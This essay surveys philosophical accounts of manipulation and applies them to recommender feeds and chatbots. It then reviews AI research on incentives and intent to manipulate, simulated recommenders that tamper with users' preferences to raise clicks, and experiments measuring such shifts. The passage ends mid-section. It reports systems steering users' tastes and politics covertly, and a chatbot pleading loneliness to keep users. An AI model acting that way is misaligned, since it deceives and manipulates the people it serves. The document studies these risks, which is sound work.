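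Rudinow also described a man, Smith, whom a psychiatric clinic refuses to admit. Smith climbs a water tower, and the police talk him down and bring him back to the clinic, which now has to take him. Smith tricked the police. He didn't change the admitting officer's mind, but he left the officer no real choice. Noggle calls the influence on the police psychological manipulation and the influence on the officer situational manipulation. A company that dropped its documentaries to get people to watch clips would be using situational manipulation. Most of the definitions here fit that case badly, because viewers can fully understand their reduced options and still have lost something.

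### Attempts to unite the definitions

The simplest fix is to define manipulation as either trickery or pressure. That covers the examples, but it doesn't explain why one word should apply to two such different things. Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation is partly deception and partly coercion. Many manipulators do use both, but some use only one.

In a 2025 book, Noggle proposes that manipulation works by inducing a mistake. Trickery induces a faulty belief, emotion or pattern of attention, while pressure induces akrasia, acting against one's own judgement about what is best. Tonya makes the second kind of mistake if she thinks on balance that she should go to the party, but gives in because she can't face more of Irving's nagging. The account has difficulty with a case where Tonya thinks it over and decides that one party isn't worth a week of his sulking. She has then acted on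 her own judgement, so on Noggle's account Irving hasn't manipulated her. A parent who buys a child an ice cream to get a quiet train journey may be making no mistake either.

Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, holds that philosophers still lack a broad theory of manipulation. He thinks no set of necessary and sufficient conditions will capture the concept. On his account, to see an influence as manipulation is to see someone operating another person as if they were a mechanism. The comparison is more or less apt depending on a cluster of features, such as whether the influence exploits psychological vulnerabilities, how transparent it is, whether its effects are unwanted, and how far it departs from what people expect in the situation. Influences therefore fall on a continuum, with no clear boundary between manipulation and other kinds of influence. The Journal of Practical Ethics has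 since published a debate in which Noggle and Cohen comment on each other's accounts.

Cohen's view suits an evaluator who wants to compare two versions of a chatbot, since one can be more manipulative than the other without either crossing a threshold. It is less useful to a developer who needs to know whether a feature is allowed.

Barnhill argued in 2022 that defining manipulation is often less important in applied ethics than identifying the feature that prompted a complaint and asking whether that feature is objectionable. Sophie Gibert goes further, arguing that manipulation is never wrong in itself and that a manipulator who does wrong does so by infringing some other right. The encyclopedia points out that she must then identify an infringed right in every clearly wrongful case, and that people should already have reason to believe in that right. Sunstein, who proposes a legal right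 against manipulation, thinks an approximate definition is enough for that purpose.

### Nudges

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein introduced the word "nudge" for a subtle change in how a choice is presented, meant to steer people towards a better option without forbidding anything or changing their incentives much. For example, a cafeteria manager might put fruit at eye level, or a surgeon who favours an operation might mention its 90% survival rate rather than its 10% death rate.

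Whether a nudge counts as manipulation depends on the definition. Few people object to nudges that merely make information easier to understand. The surgeon's framing is hidden from most patients and exploits a bias, but if the operation is best for the patient, the framing may bring their decision closer to their reasons. Gorin describes a doctor who uses framing to help a severely depressed patient make the choice that the patient's own considered judgement supports. He thinks the doctor manipulates the patient but does nothing wrong. On Noggle's 1996 definition, she may not be manipulating the patient, because she is moving the patient towards what she takes to be the ideal.

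Defenders of nudging often say that some influence is unavoidable, since something has to be at eye level and a surgeon has to mention one figure first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this doesn't excuse every act of influence. In its example, passengers on a crowded subway can't help bumping into one another, and a man takes the opportunity to bump a rival for the same job out of the door just as it closes.

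The same reply applies to feeds. Every feed has to show something first, so a company can't avoid influencing what people watch, but it can avoid ranking videos by how long they keep people watching. Ranking for watch time is a nudge in Thaler and Sunstein's sense only if the company does it to help viewers choose better. Sunstein uses a separate word, "sludge", for deliberately making an action harder than it needs to be, such as burying the setting that turns off notifications.

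### True but one-sided argument

A persuader can mislead people by choosing which truths to tell, even though rational persuasion is supposed to be the safe alternative to manipulation. In *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, Breakey (2023) imagines Anna and Bob discussing abortion. Anna is strongly pro-choice and knows some facts about fetal development that Bob would probably take as a reason for doubt. She thinks he would be wrong to do so, and she doesn't mention them.

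Breakey calls this rational manipulation, and defines it by five conditions:

- the persuader aims to convince someone of a claim;
- the persuader believes that the claim is true and justified;
- the persuader knows of some accurate information that the other person might take as important evidence against it;
- the persuader deliberately leaves that information out for fear that it will mislead;
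- the other person has no compelling reason to expect this.

The last condition exempts known advocates. Voters expect a politician to argue one side and can look for the other elsewhere. Breakey also exempts people who leave something out because they run out of time or put what they consider the best evidence first. These excuses are weaker in a long conversation, because the persuader eventually has a chance to mention the omitted facts. Hiding them in the small print counts as suppressing them.

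Breakey's main objection to rational manipulation is that it fails a "sunlight test", because it works only if the other person doesn't know about it. Bob thought he was weighing the evidence himself, but Anna had already weighed some of it for him. Breakey argues that this disregards Bob's consent and his capacity to think for himself.

Noggle's 1996 definition leads to the opposite conclusion. Anna believes that the facts are misleading, so she thinks she is keeping Bob's attention on what is relevant. Noggle and Breakey disagree because Noggle considers what the persuader is trying to do, while Breakey also considers what the listener had reason to expect.

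For an AI assistant, Breakey's approach seems more useful. Someone who asks for a summary of the evidence on a diet expects to hear about the studies that found no benefit. If a dieting company runs the assistant and says so clearly, users have some warning. If the assistant presents itself as neutral and omits those studies, users lack evidence they would have wanted, even if the company is sincere. Breakey adds that rational manipulation can still occur when expectations are unclear, as they often will be with a general-purpose assistant that also promotes its maker's products.

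### Why manipulation is wrong

Manipulation often harms people, which makes it worse, but harm can't fully explain why it is wrong. Greenspan gives the example of Tom Sawyer, who pretends to enjoy whitewashing a fence so that his friends do the job for him and even give him things for a turn. Nobody is seriously worse off. Similarly, proof that a hidden nudge helps people wouldn't settle whether it is manipulative and wrong.

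A more popular answer is that manipulation undermines autonomy. The case of Tonya and her abusive partner is difficult for this view because Irving's manipulation protects a decision she made autonomously. If manipulation were wrong only because it reduces autonomy, there would be nothing to regret about what he did.

Defenders of the autonomy explanation can deny that anything was wrong with what Irving did, or they can say that Irving reduced Tonya's autonomy for an evening to protect it for years. The second reply explains both the regret and the justification, but it won't satisfy anyone who thinks people shouldn't reduce someone else's autonomy now to give them more of it later.

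Sarah Buss doubts that manipulation undermines autonomy at all. She argues that manipulators usually leave their targets to make their own choices, and that autonomous people wouldn't reject all manipulation, since courtship would be hard to imagine without some of it. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, agrees that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, and concludes that only empirical testing can show whether manipulative technology makes people less autonomous. On this view, evidence that a shopping site tricked its users into a purchase doesn't by itself show that they have lost any control over their lives.

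Another explanation is that a manipulator treats a person as a thing to operate. Claudia Mills writes that manipulators treat reasons as "causal levers", and Renzo adds that manipulators use the victim's own capacity to reason as a means to their ends. This explains what was regrettable about Irving's help. Although he wanted what Tonya wanted, he decided for her that she would get it.

*Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) combines this Kantian complaint with the welfarist complaint that manipulators replace the choices of people who probably know their own lives best with the choices of outsiders who know less. A company whose recommender has years of viewing data may predict what someone will enjoy on Friday night better than they can, which weakens the welfarist complaint about that choice but not the Kantian one. The same data may reveal very little about whether the viewer would rather sleep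 than watch anything.

Few philosophers hold that manipulation is always wrong all things considered. An interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is seems justified. Marcia Baron thinks there is a presumption against manipulation, which a strong enough reason can outweigh. The presumption doesn't apply in some settings, such as when a playwright works on an audience's emotions or a footballer feints. Cohen rejects the presumption because he counts much of the tact people use in awkward conversations as manipulation. He and Baron disagree partly about how broadly to use the word, so a company that learns its feature is "manipulative" should ask in which sense.

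### Six test cases

The definitions are easier to compare when applied to particular designs. In each case below, someone at the company is assumed to have chosen the design and to know how it works.

An assistant openly argues that a viewer should go to bed earlier, and links to its sources. The writer of an accurate summary of sleep research leaves out some findings for fear that they would mislead readers, who expect a balanced account. A video about an ordinary storm has a thumbnail of a screaming face. Autoplay starts the next clip after five seconds, with a visible button to cancel. A countdown shows a discount ending in ten minutes, but restarts whenever the page reloads. A chatbot says it will be lonely if the user leaves, though its developer believes it feels nothing.

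| Case | Bypasses reason | Hidden influence | Interferes with reasons | Trickery | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open argument with sources | No | No | No | No | No |
| True but selective summary | No | Yes | Probably not | No | No |
| Alarming thumbnail | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Autoplay | Nearly | No | Depends on the aim | Depends on the aim | Barely |
| False countdown | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
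| Chatbot's plea | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |

None of the five definitions counts the open argument as manipulation. Gorin would add a condition about why the company chose the argument. A company that chose it only because it worked, and would have used a bad argument just as readily, could still be manipulating people.

The false countdown counts as manipulation under every definition except the first, though Barnhill might call it a plain lie instead. The chatbot's plea counts under almost as many. The user can see the appeal to guilt, but not that the developer thinks there is nobody to feel guilty about. If a chatbot really could be lonely, the plea might be honest, and the only remaining problem would be the pressure it puts on the user, as when a friend says the same thing to someone who is leaving. A company can drop both designs before philosophers agree on a definition.

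The thumbnail is manipulative because it causes more fear than the storm warrants. A picture of the actual storm would not be manipulative, even if it were frightening.

The definitions classify the selective summary differently because its writer is sincere. If the writer thought the omitted findings were good evidence, the summary would also count as trickery and as interference with readers' reasons. Readers would see the same page whether or not the writer was sincere, and on Breakey's account they have a complaint in both cases.

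Autoplay comes closest to bypassing reason, since the next clip starts without the viewer deciding anything. But it involves no secrecy or falsehood, and the viewer can stop it with one tap. On Noggle's 2025 account, whether autoplay manipulates depends on the viewer. Someone who has decided to go to bed but watches four more clips has made the kind of mistake he describes, while someone happily settled in for the evening has not.

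Barnhill's advice to look for the specific feature helps most here. Autoplay keeps showing clips until the viewer acts to stop it. The company could instead make a random half of its viewers tap to see each new clip, and ask both groups in advance when they plan to stop. If those who have to tap keep to their plans much more often, autoplay has been overriding decisions that people had already made, and the company has a reason to change the default whether or not anyone calls it manipulation.

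## Judging influence that nobody intended

In the six test cases, someone at the company had chosen the design and knew how it worked. A recommender can also learn a pattern that nobody chose. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024) describes an imaginary engineer at Instagram who trains a system to suggest interesting videos and advertisements, using watch time and clicks to measure interest. The system learns to show Americans of every political persuasion far-right videos that call for insurrection, alongside advertisements for guns, which the engineer did not expect. Some viewers sympathise with the videos and others find them repulsive, but both groups keep watching and clicking.

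### Whether a machine can manipulate

Many philosophers think that only something capable of acting intentionally can manipulate. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, illustrate this with an apology that Marcia Baron finds strange, in which someone says they're sorry for manipulating you but didn't mean to and hadn't realised they were doing it. If manipulation does require intention, a recommender is at most a tool that can help the people at a company manipulate others more effectively.

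That fits a company that adopts watch time as its objective after learning that doing so keeps people up at night, but it fits the engineer badly. One could say the engineer manipulated nobody but was negligent in releasing a system without checking what it had learned. This assigns blame sensibly, but it leaves no word for what happened to the viewers, which is the same whether or not the engineer knows about it.

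In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Michael Klenk distinguishes manipulated behaviour from manipulative behaviour and starts with the viewers who are manipulated. He argues that behaviour is manipulated when an injustice explains it in the relevant way. Technology that enables injustice can therefore leave people manipulated even when there is no manipulator. But applying this account to feeds first requires a theory of which ones are unjust.

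The Cardiff article also drops the requirement of intention, but it can't count everything that bypasses someone's rational decision-making as manipulation. Daniel, who is three months sober, sees a stranger who looks like his former partner and suddenly wants to get drunk, but the stranger hasn't manipulated him. The article therefore adds that a feature is manipulative only if its tendency to influence people in this way partly explains why it is there. The stranger doesn't look that way because of the effect on Daniel, whereas the system shows the insurrection videos partly because they keep people watching longer than they would rationally choose to. Biologists explain some orchids in the same way: nobody designed the flower to fool male bees, but it looks like a female bee because the resemblance fools them.

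On this view, the algorithm itself is the manipulator. Researchers at Cardiff University conclude that this doesn't excuse companies, which must take precautions before releasing such systems, whatever their engineers intended.

### Influence without care for reasons

Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, defines manipulation as careless influence. On his account, a person acts manipulatively if they try to get someone to do, think or feel something without caring whether their method shows that person any reasons to do so. The manipulator would have used the method even if it showed none. Influence can be manipulative even if the target notices it or benefits from it.

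Caring about the result is therefore not enough to avoid manipulation. Klenk counts the cafeteria manager who nudges pupils towards fruit as manipulating them, even if the manager cares about their health, because the manager chose the shelf for its effectiveness. Someone who puts up a poster explaining the real benefits of a medicine can avoid manipulating readers without caring about their wider aims. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk (2024) replaced the term "carelessness" with "indifference" because "carelessness" suggested lazy people, and many manipulators plan meticulously.

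The definition covers a lot of innocent behaviour. A father who sings to get his toddler into her shoes, and would have sung anything that worked, is manipulating her by this definition, as are many shopkeepers with their customers. Klenk accepts this because he uses the word neutrally. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, he adds that it is often acceptable for parents to manipulate small children, but less so as the children get better at responding to reasons. His position is consistent, but it means a company that finds its feed manipulative must still ask whether people in that setting are owed reasons before it can decide whether to change the feed. Someone asking an assistant about a loan surely is owed them, but someone looking for a comedy may not be.

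To test a design, Klenk asks what its makers would have done if it had revealed no reasons. His example is the push messages that the meditation app Headspace sends its users. If the designers would have sent them anyway, because they wanted people to open the app more often, the messages are manipulative. (Klenk's text gives the answers the other way round at this point, but his own definition requires this reading.)

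The account is harder to apply to a ranking model, because the model can't care about anything. Jongepier and Klenk ask whether a manipulator must at least be capable of care. A fallen tree that blocks a road doesn't disregard drivers' reasons, and perhaps a ranking formula doesn't either. Klenk had earlier raised the opposite worry, that machines may be unable to influence people without manipulating them, because they can't grasp what a reason is. By that standard, a library's search engine would be manipulative even when it lists the right book first. The worry is also less convincing for current AI assistants, which can set out the considerations for and against a decision.

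Klenk's 2024 version avoids the problem by replacing intention with function. An influence is manipulative if its function is to affect people and the aim of revealing reasons doesn't explain the choice of method. His example is YouTube's "watch next" ranking, whose function is to keep people watching. Its selection of an extremist video doesn't depend on whether the video gives the user any reason to watch.

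The viewer's company could look for evidence in its own past decisions. Suppose it once tested previews that accurately showed what each video contained, found that they cut watch time by 2%, and dropped them. That one decision might have another explanation, but if the company made the same choice whenever informing viewers reduced watch time, it would be hard to argue that revealing reasons had any part in the design. Klenk admits that the account needs a fuller description of what revealing reasons involves, and that it may classify too many AI systems as manipulative.

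### Small effects on many people

Some political philosophers think we miss most of what is wrong with automated influence when we ask whether a feed manipulated a particular viewer. Targeted advertising seldom has much effect on any one person, and the choice it influences is often trivial. But small effects add up across a population. If a feed gives each of ten million people a one-in-200 chance of voting differently, it changes about 50,000 votes. The few people who control such a system have power over everyone else that the public never agreed to give them.

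This objection doesn't depend on intent. A ranking tuned for engagement may lead people to human manipulators because the manipulators' lies are engaging. People who think a feed controls their fellow citizens may also stop debating with them in good faith, even if the feed has much less influence than they think. Letting users opt out does little to solve these problems, because a model trained on those who stay can still make predictions about those who leave.

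The objection explains why an influence could matter even if it is too weak to seriously wrong any one viewer. It is less useful to an engineer choosing between two rankings that would give the company the same power, because the engineer needs to know how the rankings treat the viewer differently.

### Incentives

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, describe manipulation along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They don't combine these into a definition, because they find problems with including each one.

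In their usage, a system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour increases its reward in training. Researchers study incentives with causal influence diagrams, which show what the system decides, what it is trained to increase, and the variables in between. A simple diagram for a feed has two routes from the decision to the reward:

items shown → preferences → clicks → reward

items shown → clicks → reward

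The lower route exists because people can click only on what they see. The upper route may give the system an incentive to change the viewer's preferences. A system has an instrumental control incentive on preferences if its decision can increase its reward by changing them.

*Agent Incentives* (2021) proves that no system matching a diagram has such an incentive unless a route from the decision to the reward runs through the variable in question. If there is such a route, the paper proves only that at least one matching system has the incentive. An evaluator still has to find out how strongly the items affect preferences and whether the change increases the reward.

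An earlier paper, *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), explains why the route has to start from the system's own decision. Previous definitions overstated the system's incentives because they included events it couldn't bring about. For example, a feed would get more clicks if the viewer's employer shortened the working day, but the feed can't make that happen by changing its rankings.

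To check incentives in a real system, an evaluator would draw the diagram from the training setup and test the arrows by experiment. The stated objective isn't enough. Carroll and colleagues point out that a language model trained only to imitate internet text can pick up manipulative ways of writing from it. It may also be unclear what to draw, because the diagram treats preferences as a single variable, but nobody knows exactly where a viewer's preferences end and their beliefs begin.

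### Intent as planning

A system may never act on its incentives, because it has too little data, its training ends too early or it settles on a mediocre strategy. It may also do something manipulative once while trying out random actions. Carroll and colleagues use "intent" to pick out systems that act on their incentives reliably. In their sense, a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They are not suggesting that the system has a mind, and they still hold its designers responsible for what it does.

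They report two more precise definitions of intention. Roughly, for Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, a system intends an action if it performed the action, had alternatives, and expected none of them to do better, given its own model of the world and measure of success. Under this definition, a feed intended to show clips, but we still can't tell whether it intended to change the viewer's taste. Henry Ashton, one of Carroll's co-authors, defines intending a result. The system must have had alternatives, be able to observe when the result occurs, foresee that its action will cause the result, and benefit from it. A feed that changes a viewer's taste could meet all four conditions, although it observes clicks and can only infer the taste behind them.

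Both definitions are hard to check without access to the system's model of the world, which many systems don't store in a readable form. Carroll and colleagues therefore suggest a behavioural test, which they adapt from work by Kenton and colleagues on identifying agents. The evaluator changes how the system's actions affect people and checks whether its behaviour changes in response. If it changes in ways that maintain or increase the system's influence, the system appears to be planning.

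For a feed, an evaluator would normally run this test on simulated viewers, so the result is only as reliable as the simulation. Inspecting the model's internals might help, but the evaluator could miss a plan to change someone's mind if the system represents the viewer in terms that match no human idea of taste or belief.

### Covertness and harm

Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires some covertness. Like Susser and colleagues, they class influence that people know about as either persuasion or coercion, though they distinguish the two by whether people accept the influence. One of Klenk's examples casts doubt on this view. Marianne, a moderate Republican, believes that Twitter's ranking favours posts that provoke her, and knows that the radicals she follows write them for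 that purpose. Reading them still makes her angrier at the media and the left. Nobody coerced her, since she could have closed the app. Klenk also warns that if an influence stops being manipulation once people notice it, governments will find it easier to educate users than to regulate companies.

Asking people whether a feed has changed them is unreliable, because they may be mistaken or may agree with whatever the question suggests. Carroll and colleagues propose measuring how well people understand the system instead. A company could show viewers two videos and ask which one the feed would rank higher after a week of watching clips. Viewers who do no better than chance don't understand what the feed is doing, though even those who do well may not know why it does it.

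Carroll and colleagues cite Richens and colleagues' definition of harm, under which an action harms someone if they would have been better off on balance without it. Checking this requires a baseline. Using the viewer's original preferences would count everything they learned from the news as harm, while using the preferences they would have developed without a recommender means assuming that those changes are harmless. A company could compare its viewers with others randomly assigned to a balanced feed, but it would still need one of the earlier accounts of preferences to decide which outcomes are worse.

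Some researchers try to avoid that judgement by treating all intentional influence on people as manipulation. But a program that chooses the order of maths exercises is supposed to change what students believe, and people can ask a recommender to get them interested in mathematics.

### Two feeds that show the same clips

Suppose the company has two versions of its feed. One ranks items by the chance of a click tonight, and the other plans over several months. For simplicity, each feed shows the viewer one item tonight and one item later. Tonight the viewer has a 50% chance of opening a clip and a 45% chance of opening a documentary. Seeing a clip tonight raises their chance of opening a clip later to 70%. Otherwise, the chances stay the same.

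The next-click feed shows a clip, because 50% is more than 45%. The planning feed adds up the clicks it expects:

clip tonight = 0.50 + 0.70 = 1.20

documentary tonight = 0.45 + 0.50 = 0.95

The next-click feed also shows a clip, so the company's logs look identical. Only the planning feed has an incentive to change the viewer's later taste. The next-click feed's reward ends with tonight's click, before such a change could increase it. That feed may still have an incentive to affect the viewer's mood in the moment, which Carroll and colleagues suggest partly explains the spread of clickbait and angry posts.

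The planning feed's incentive doesn't show that it chose the clip in order to change the viewer. If an evaluator runs a simulation in which clips don't affect taste, the planning feed's expected clicks are 1.00 if it starts with a clip and 0.95 if it starts with a documentary, so it still shows the clip.

A more revealing simulation sets the initial probability of a click on a clip at 40%, below that for a documentary. The next-click feed switches to the documentary. If clips still raise the later probability to 70%, starting with a clip yields 1.10 expected clicks and starting with a documentary yields 0.90, so the planning feed keeps showing the clip. If clips have no effect on taste, starting with a clip yields only 0.85, and the planning feed switches to the documentary. The planning feed therefore passes up a likelier click tonight only when doing so changes the viewer's taste, which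 is good evidence of intent in Carroll and colleagues' sense. A badly trained planner with the same incentive might show the documentary in every simulation.

| Axis | Next-click feed | Planning feed |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive to change later taste | No | Yes |
| Intent to change later taste | No | Yes, if it passes the second simulation |
| Covertness | Viewers can roughly guess the aim | Viewers are unlikely to guess the aim |
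| Harm from these clips | Same | Same |

The harm is the same because the viewer sees the same clips either way. The next-click feed raises their later chance of opening a clip to 70% just as surely, even though it has no incentive to do so. The planning feed might select clips to change a taste, based on wrong predictions about people, and the taste might never move, so an evaluator has to study the viewer to find out whether the viewer changed.

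Intent still matters for predicting what each feed will do next. If the viewer starts to tire of clips, the next-click feed will soon offer something else, while the planning feed may keep showing them as long as it predicts the taste will return. Klenk's account doesn't capture this difference. Neither feed selects clips because they reveal reasons, so both count as manipulative.

The next-click feed may still have been selected for its influence on viewers. Carroll and colleagues note that companies repeatedly retrain and adjust such systems, which can favour long-term strategies even when each model predicts only the next click. Suppose a company tries twenty versions of the feed and keeps the one with the highest watch time after three months. No version is built to pursue long-term effects, but the company's choice favours versions that happen to change viewers in ways that increase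 watch time. The evaluator therefore also needs to test the selection process, by asking whether the company would have kept the same version if that version had not changed viewers' tastes.

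## Measuring how a recommender changes what people want

It takes an experiment on people to find out whether a feed has changed what any viewer wants, because testing the feed's incentives and plans doesn't show this. The company has to choose a baseline, measure preferences by some means other than clicks on that feed, and compare groups of viewers. Then it has to restore the options the feed had cut back and measure again.

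### Choosing a baseline

The easiest baseline to obtain is the viewers' own earlier preferences. But this comparison can't separate the feed's effect from the effects of everything else that happened in those weeks, such as school holidays or a run of very good new clips. Randomly assigning viewers to the feed under test or to an alternative avoids this problem, because both groups live through the same weeks. The difference between the groups then measures the feed's effect relative to that alternative.

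An experiment that compares a feed with no feed at all measures the effect of the whole service, including whatever people do instead of using it. A chronological feed comes closer to isolating the effect of the ranking, but it shows posts from accounts that people may have followed because an earlier ranking suggested them. A random feed avoids that problem but has the same mix as the catalogue, so if 70% of the videos are clips, about 70% of the videos it offers will be too. Another version of the company's own feed is the most useful comparison for choosing between two designs, but it can't reveal an effect that both versions share.

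None of these baselines shows how tastes would have developed "naturally", since people always choose from what somebody has put in front of them. A company should therefore name the baseline whenever it reports a result, as in "The feed raised the preference for clips by 30 points compared with a balanced feed".

### Measuring outside the feed

Clicks on the feed depend on what it offers as well as on what viewers want. The company could instead measure preferences with a separate test, sent to each viewer before the experiment and again at the end. The test contains twenty pairs of videos, each with a clip and a documentary on a similar subject, displayed equally prominently. Neither ranking model picks the pairs. Viewers choose one video from each pair and then get one of their choices to watch, which gives them some reason to answer carefully. The company uses the share of clips they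 choose as its measure of their preference.

Everyone in both groups has to take the final test, including people who have stopped using the feed. Suppose half the viewers in a group choose clips over documentaries 20% of the time and the other half do so 60% of the time, for an average of 40%. If three-quarters of the documentary lovers quit, the average among the remaining viewers rises to 52%, although nobody's taste has changed.

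### An invented experiment

Suppose the company randomly assigns viewers to its engagement feed or to a comparison feed that ignores watch time and offers clips and documentaries equally often. At the start, both groups choose clips 40% of the time when the test offers clips and documentaries equally. After twelve weeks, the engagement group chooses clips 85% of the time and the comparison group 55%.

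effect of the engagement feed = (85 − 40) − (55 − 40) = 30 percentage points

Without the comparison group, the company would have put the effect at 45 points. Fifteen of those points could come from better clips, the season or something the two feeds have in common.

The company then gives the engagement group a month of balanced offers, and the group's share of clips falls to 60%. To interpret the fall, the company needs to test the comparison group again. If that group is still at 55%, the difference between the groups has shrunk from 30 points to 5. The company should also keep a random part of the engagement group on the old feed during that month, to check whether viewers would have tired of clips anyway.

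The engagement feed raised viewers' average preference for clips, and most of the increase was gone after a month of balanced offers. The results don't show how the change was distributed among viewers. Every viewer may have shifted by 30 points, or three-quarters of them may have shifted by 40 points and the rest not at all.

These results also don't show whether the preference was adaptive in Elster's sense, because a fading habit or a new taste for documentaries would produce the same fall as sour grapes. The remaining 5 points could likewise come from discovery or from a more persistent habit.

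The results also don't show manipulation, since a feed that openly recommended clips and explained why could have changed what viewers wanted as much as one that secretly exploited their tiredness. Finding no change wouldn't rule out that the company tried to manipulate viewers, because such an attempt can fail.

### Simulated users

Much of the early research used simulated users, because researchers can read their preferences directly and test feeds on them that might harm real people. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike studied the incentive a system has to improve its score by changing the people whose behaviour it predicts, in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020). They called this incentive hidden if the system wouldn't learn to act on it, and asked which changes in training might reveal it.

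In one test, Krueger and colleagues had a learner play a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round, but having cooperated in the previous round adds a full point. A learner that always cooperates therefore averages 0 per round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. They trained the learners only on the current round's reward, which should have taught the learners to defect.

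Learners trained in the ordinary way passed the test. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Large populations often failed by learning to cooperate, because the selection favoured learners that gave up points in one round to gain more in the next, although their own objective didn't reward this. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, also failed in three of five runs, without any selection among learners. So training a feed only on the next click makes long-term influence less likely but doesn't rule it out.

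Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news service. Showing readers an article always increased their interest in its topic, and readers returned more often when the top article interested them more. In 20 trials, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further. The mix of readers changed faster too, and after a few hundred steps only one type usually remained. The researchers tried moving each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that it couldn't benefit from its earlier influence. This worked well in the simple tests but not in the news service.

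In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) define a recommender as exploiting user tampering if it ever recommends something different from what the same training would have taught it to recommend in a world where recommendations had no effect on preferences.

In one simulation, a Q-learning recommender was trained to show each user 30 political posts, chosen from a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. A "strong left" user started with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on either of the others. Seeing posts from the opposing side made users more likely to click on posts from their own, up to a limit of 75%. The recommender learned to spend roughly the first quarter of the session working out a left-wing user's politics. It then showed mostly right-wing posts, which the user seldom clicked,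 before returning to left-wing posts, which the user now clicked more often. It tampered with the preferences of every type of user except the centrist.

This can increase total clicks. Each right-wing post gets 0.3 fewer expected clicks than a left-wing post shown to an unchanged user. If ten right-wing posts raised the user's chance of clicking on left-wing posts from 40% to 75%, the recommender would lose 3 expected clicks, then gain 0.35 on each later left-wing post. After nine of those, it would have a net gain.

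Kasirzadeh and Evans used a greatly simplified model of how people become polarised, and a form of Q-learning that provably converges on the best strategy. Their result shows that tampering was the best strategy in that model, but not whether a commercial recommender would find such a strategy with real people.

### Safe shifts

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to forecast how a feed would change users' preferences before a company releases it. They trained a model on logs of what users had seen and chosen. The model estimates a user's next preferences from their history, then predicts their choice using an assumed rule about how people choose. Training adjusts the model so that it assigns higher probability to the choices in the logs. To forecast a new feed's effects, the researchers have the feed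 select items to show, use the model to simulate the user's choice, add the items and the choice to the history, and repeat.

Carroll and colleagues list some "safe shifts" in preferences that they are willing to trust, rather than trying to define good and bad changes, and flag feeds whose effects depart from them. One safe shift is no change from the user's initial preferences. The other is the change that would occur under a random recommender, which they call a natural preference shift and use to approximate having no recommender. To compare a feed with these shifts, they calculate how much users would have valued the items they chose under it if they had kept their initial preferences, or if they had developed their preferences under the random recommender instead.

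The simulation used 10,000 user histories of ten steps each. The researchers compared feeds trained for immediate engagement with feeds trained for long-term engagement, and added a penalty for departing from the safe shifts. The table gives total scores for the chosen items, calculated from the simulated users' true preferences.

| Feed | Value by users' current preferences | Value by their initial preferences | Value by preferences under a random feed |
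|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term engagement, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term feed without a penalty scores best on current preferences because it has driven users towards tastes that are easier to satisfy. By the other two measures, its items have negative value. The penalty largely prevents this but lowers the score on current preferences by 30%, a reduction that Carroll and colleagues call slight but a company might not.

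A real company can't observe its users' true preferences and would have to rely on the learned model. When the researchers scored the feeds using that model, the unpenalised long-term feed got 1.28 by initial preferences and 2.05 by preferences under a random feed. The penalised feed still scored higher, but the unpenalised feed looked mildly beneficial when it was actually harmful. The method is therefore safer for comparing feeds than for deciding whether one feed is acceptable.

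Both baselines also have faults. Carroll and colleagues don't want a system that tries to keep people's tastes fixed, and they admit that any list of safe shifts will leave out some harmless ones. For example, a viewer who discovers instrument makers through the feed may develop tastes that differ from both baselines.

### What simulated users leave out

Most of these models assume that users respond passively to what they see. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, modelled users who click less often when they notice that their opinions have drifted. Under some conditions, these users stop clicking almost entirely, and the recommender can then affect them only through friends who keep clicking.

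Their model also assumes that people drift back towards their original opinions when they stop clicking. Ignoring the influence of friends, suppose that a user's opinion after a click is a weighted average, with a weight of 0.5 on their original opinion, 0.3 on their latest one and 0.2 on the recommended content. A user who starts at 0 and keeps clicking on content at 1 settles at about 0.29. If the user stops clicking, their opinion falls to 0.11 after one step and 0.04 after two. A company can't use such a model to predict whether viewers will return to documentaries, because the model already assumes that they will.

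Carroll and colleagues expect real people's preferences to depend on beliefs about the world, which their simulated users don't have. They also acknowledge that their measure of preference describes what people choose in the moment and captures long-term preferences poorly. For example, none of their simulated users could choose to watch clips at midnight and regret it the next morning.

### Experiments on real people

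The largest recent experiments on people concern politics rather than entertainment. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Liu, Hu and colleagues built a YouTube-like platform and ran four experiments with 8,883 people in total. In three of them, each person started with a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose more videos from YouTube's own recommendations, which the researchers had rearranged. Some people got slanted recommendations, in which three out of four took the same side as the previous video, and others got an even split. Sessions averaged 23 minutes.

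The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Compared with the even split, the liberal share of the videos conservatives watched was 12 percentage points lower, and the liberal share of the videos liberals watched was 6 points higher. But the change in options alone would have shifted the choices of people picking at random by about 12 points, so these figures aren't evidence of new tastes.

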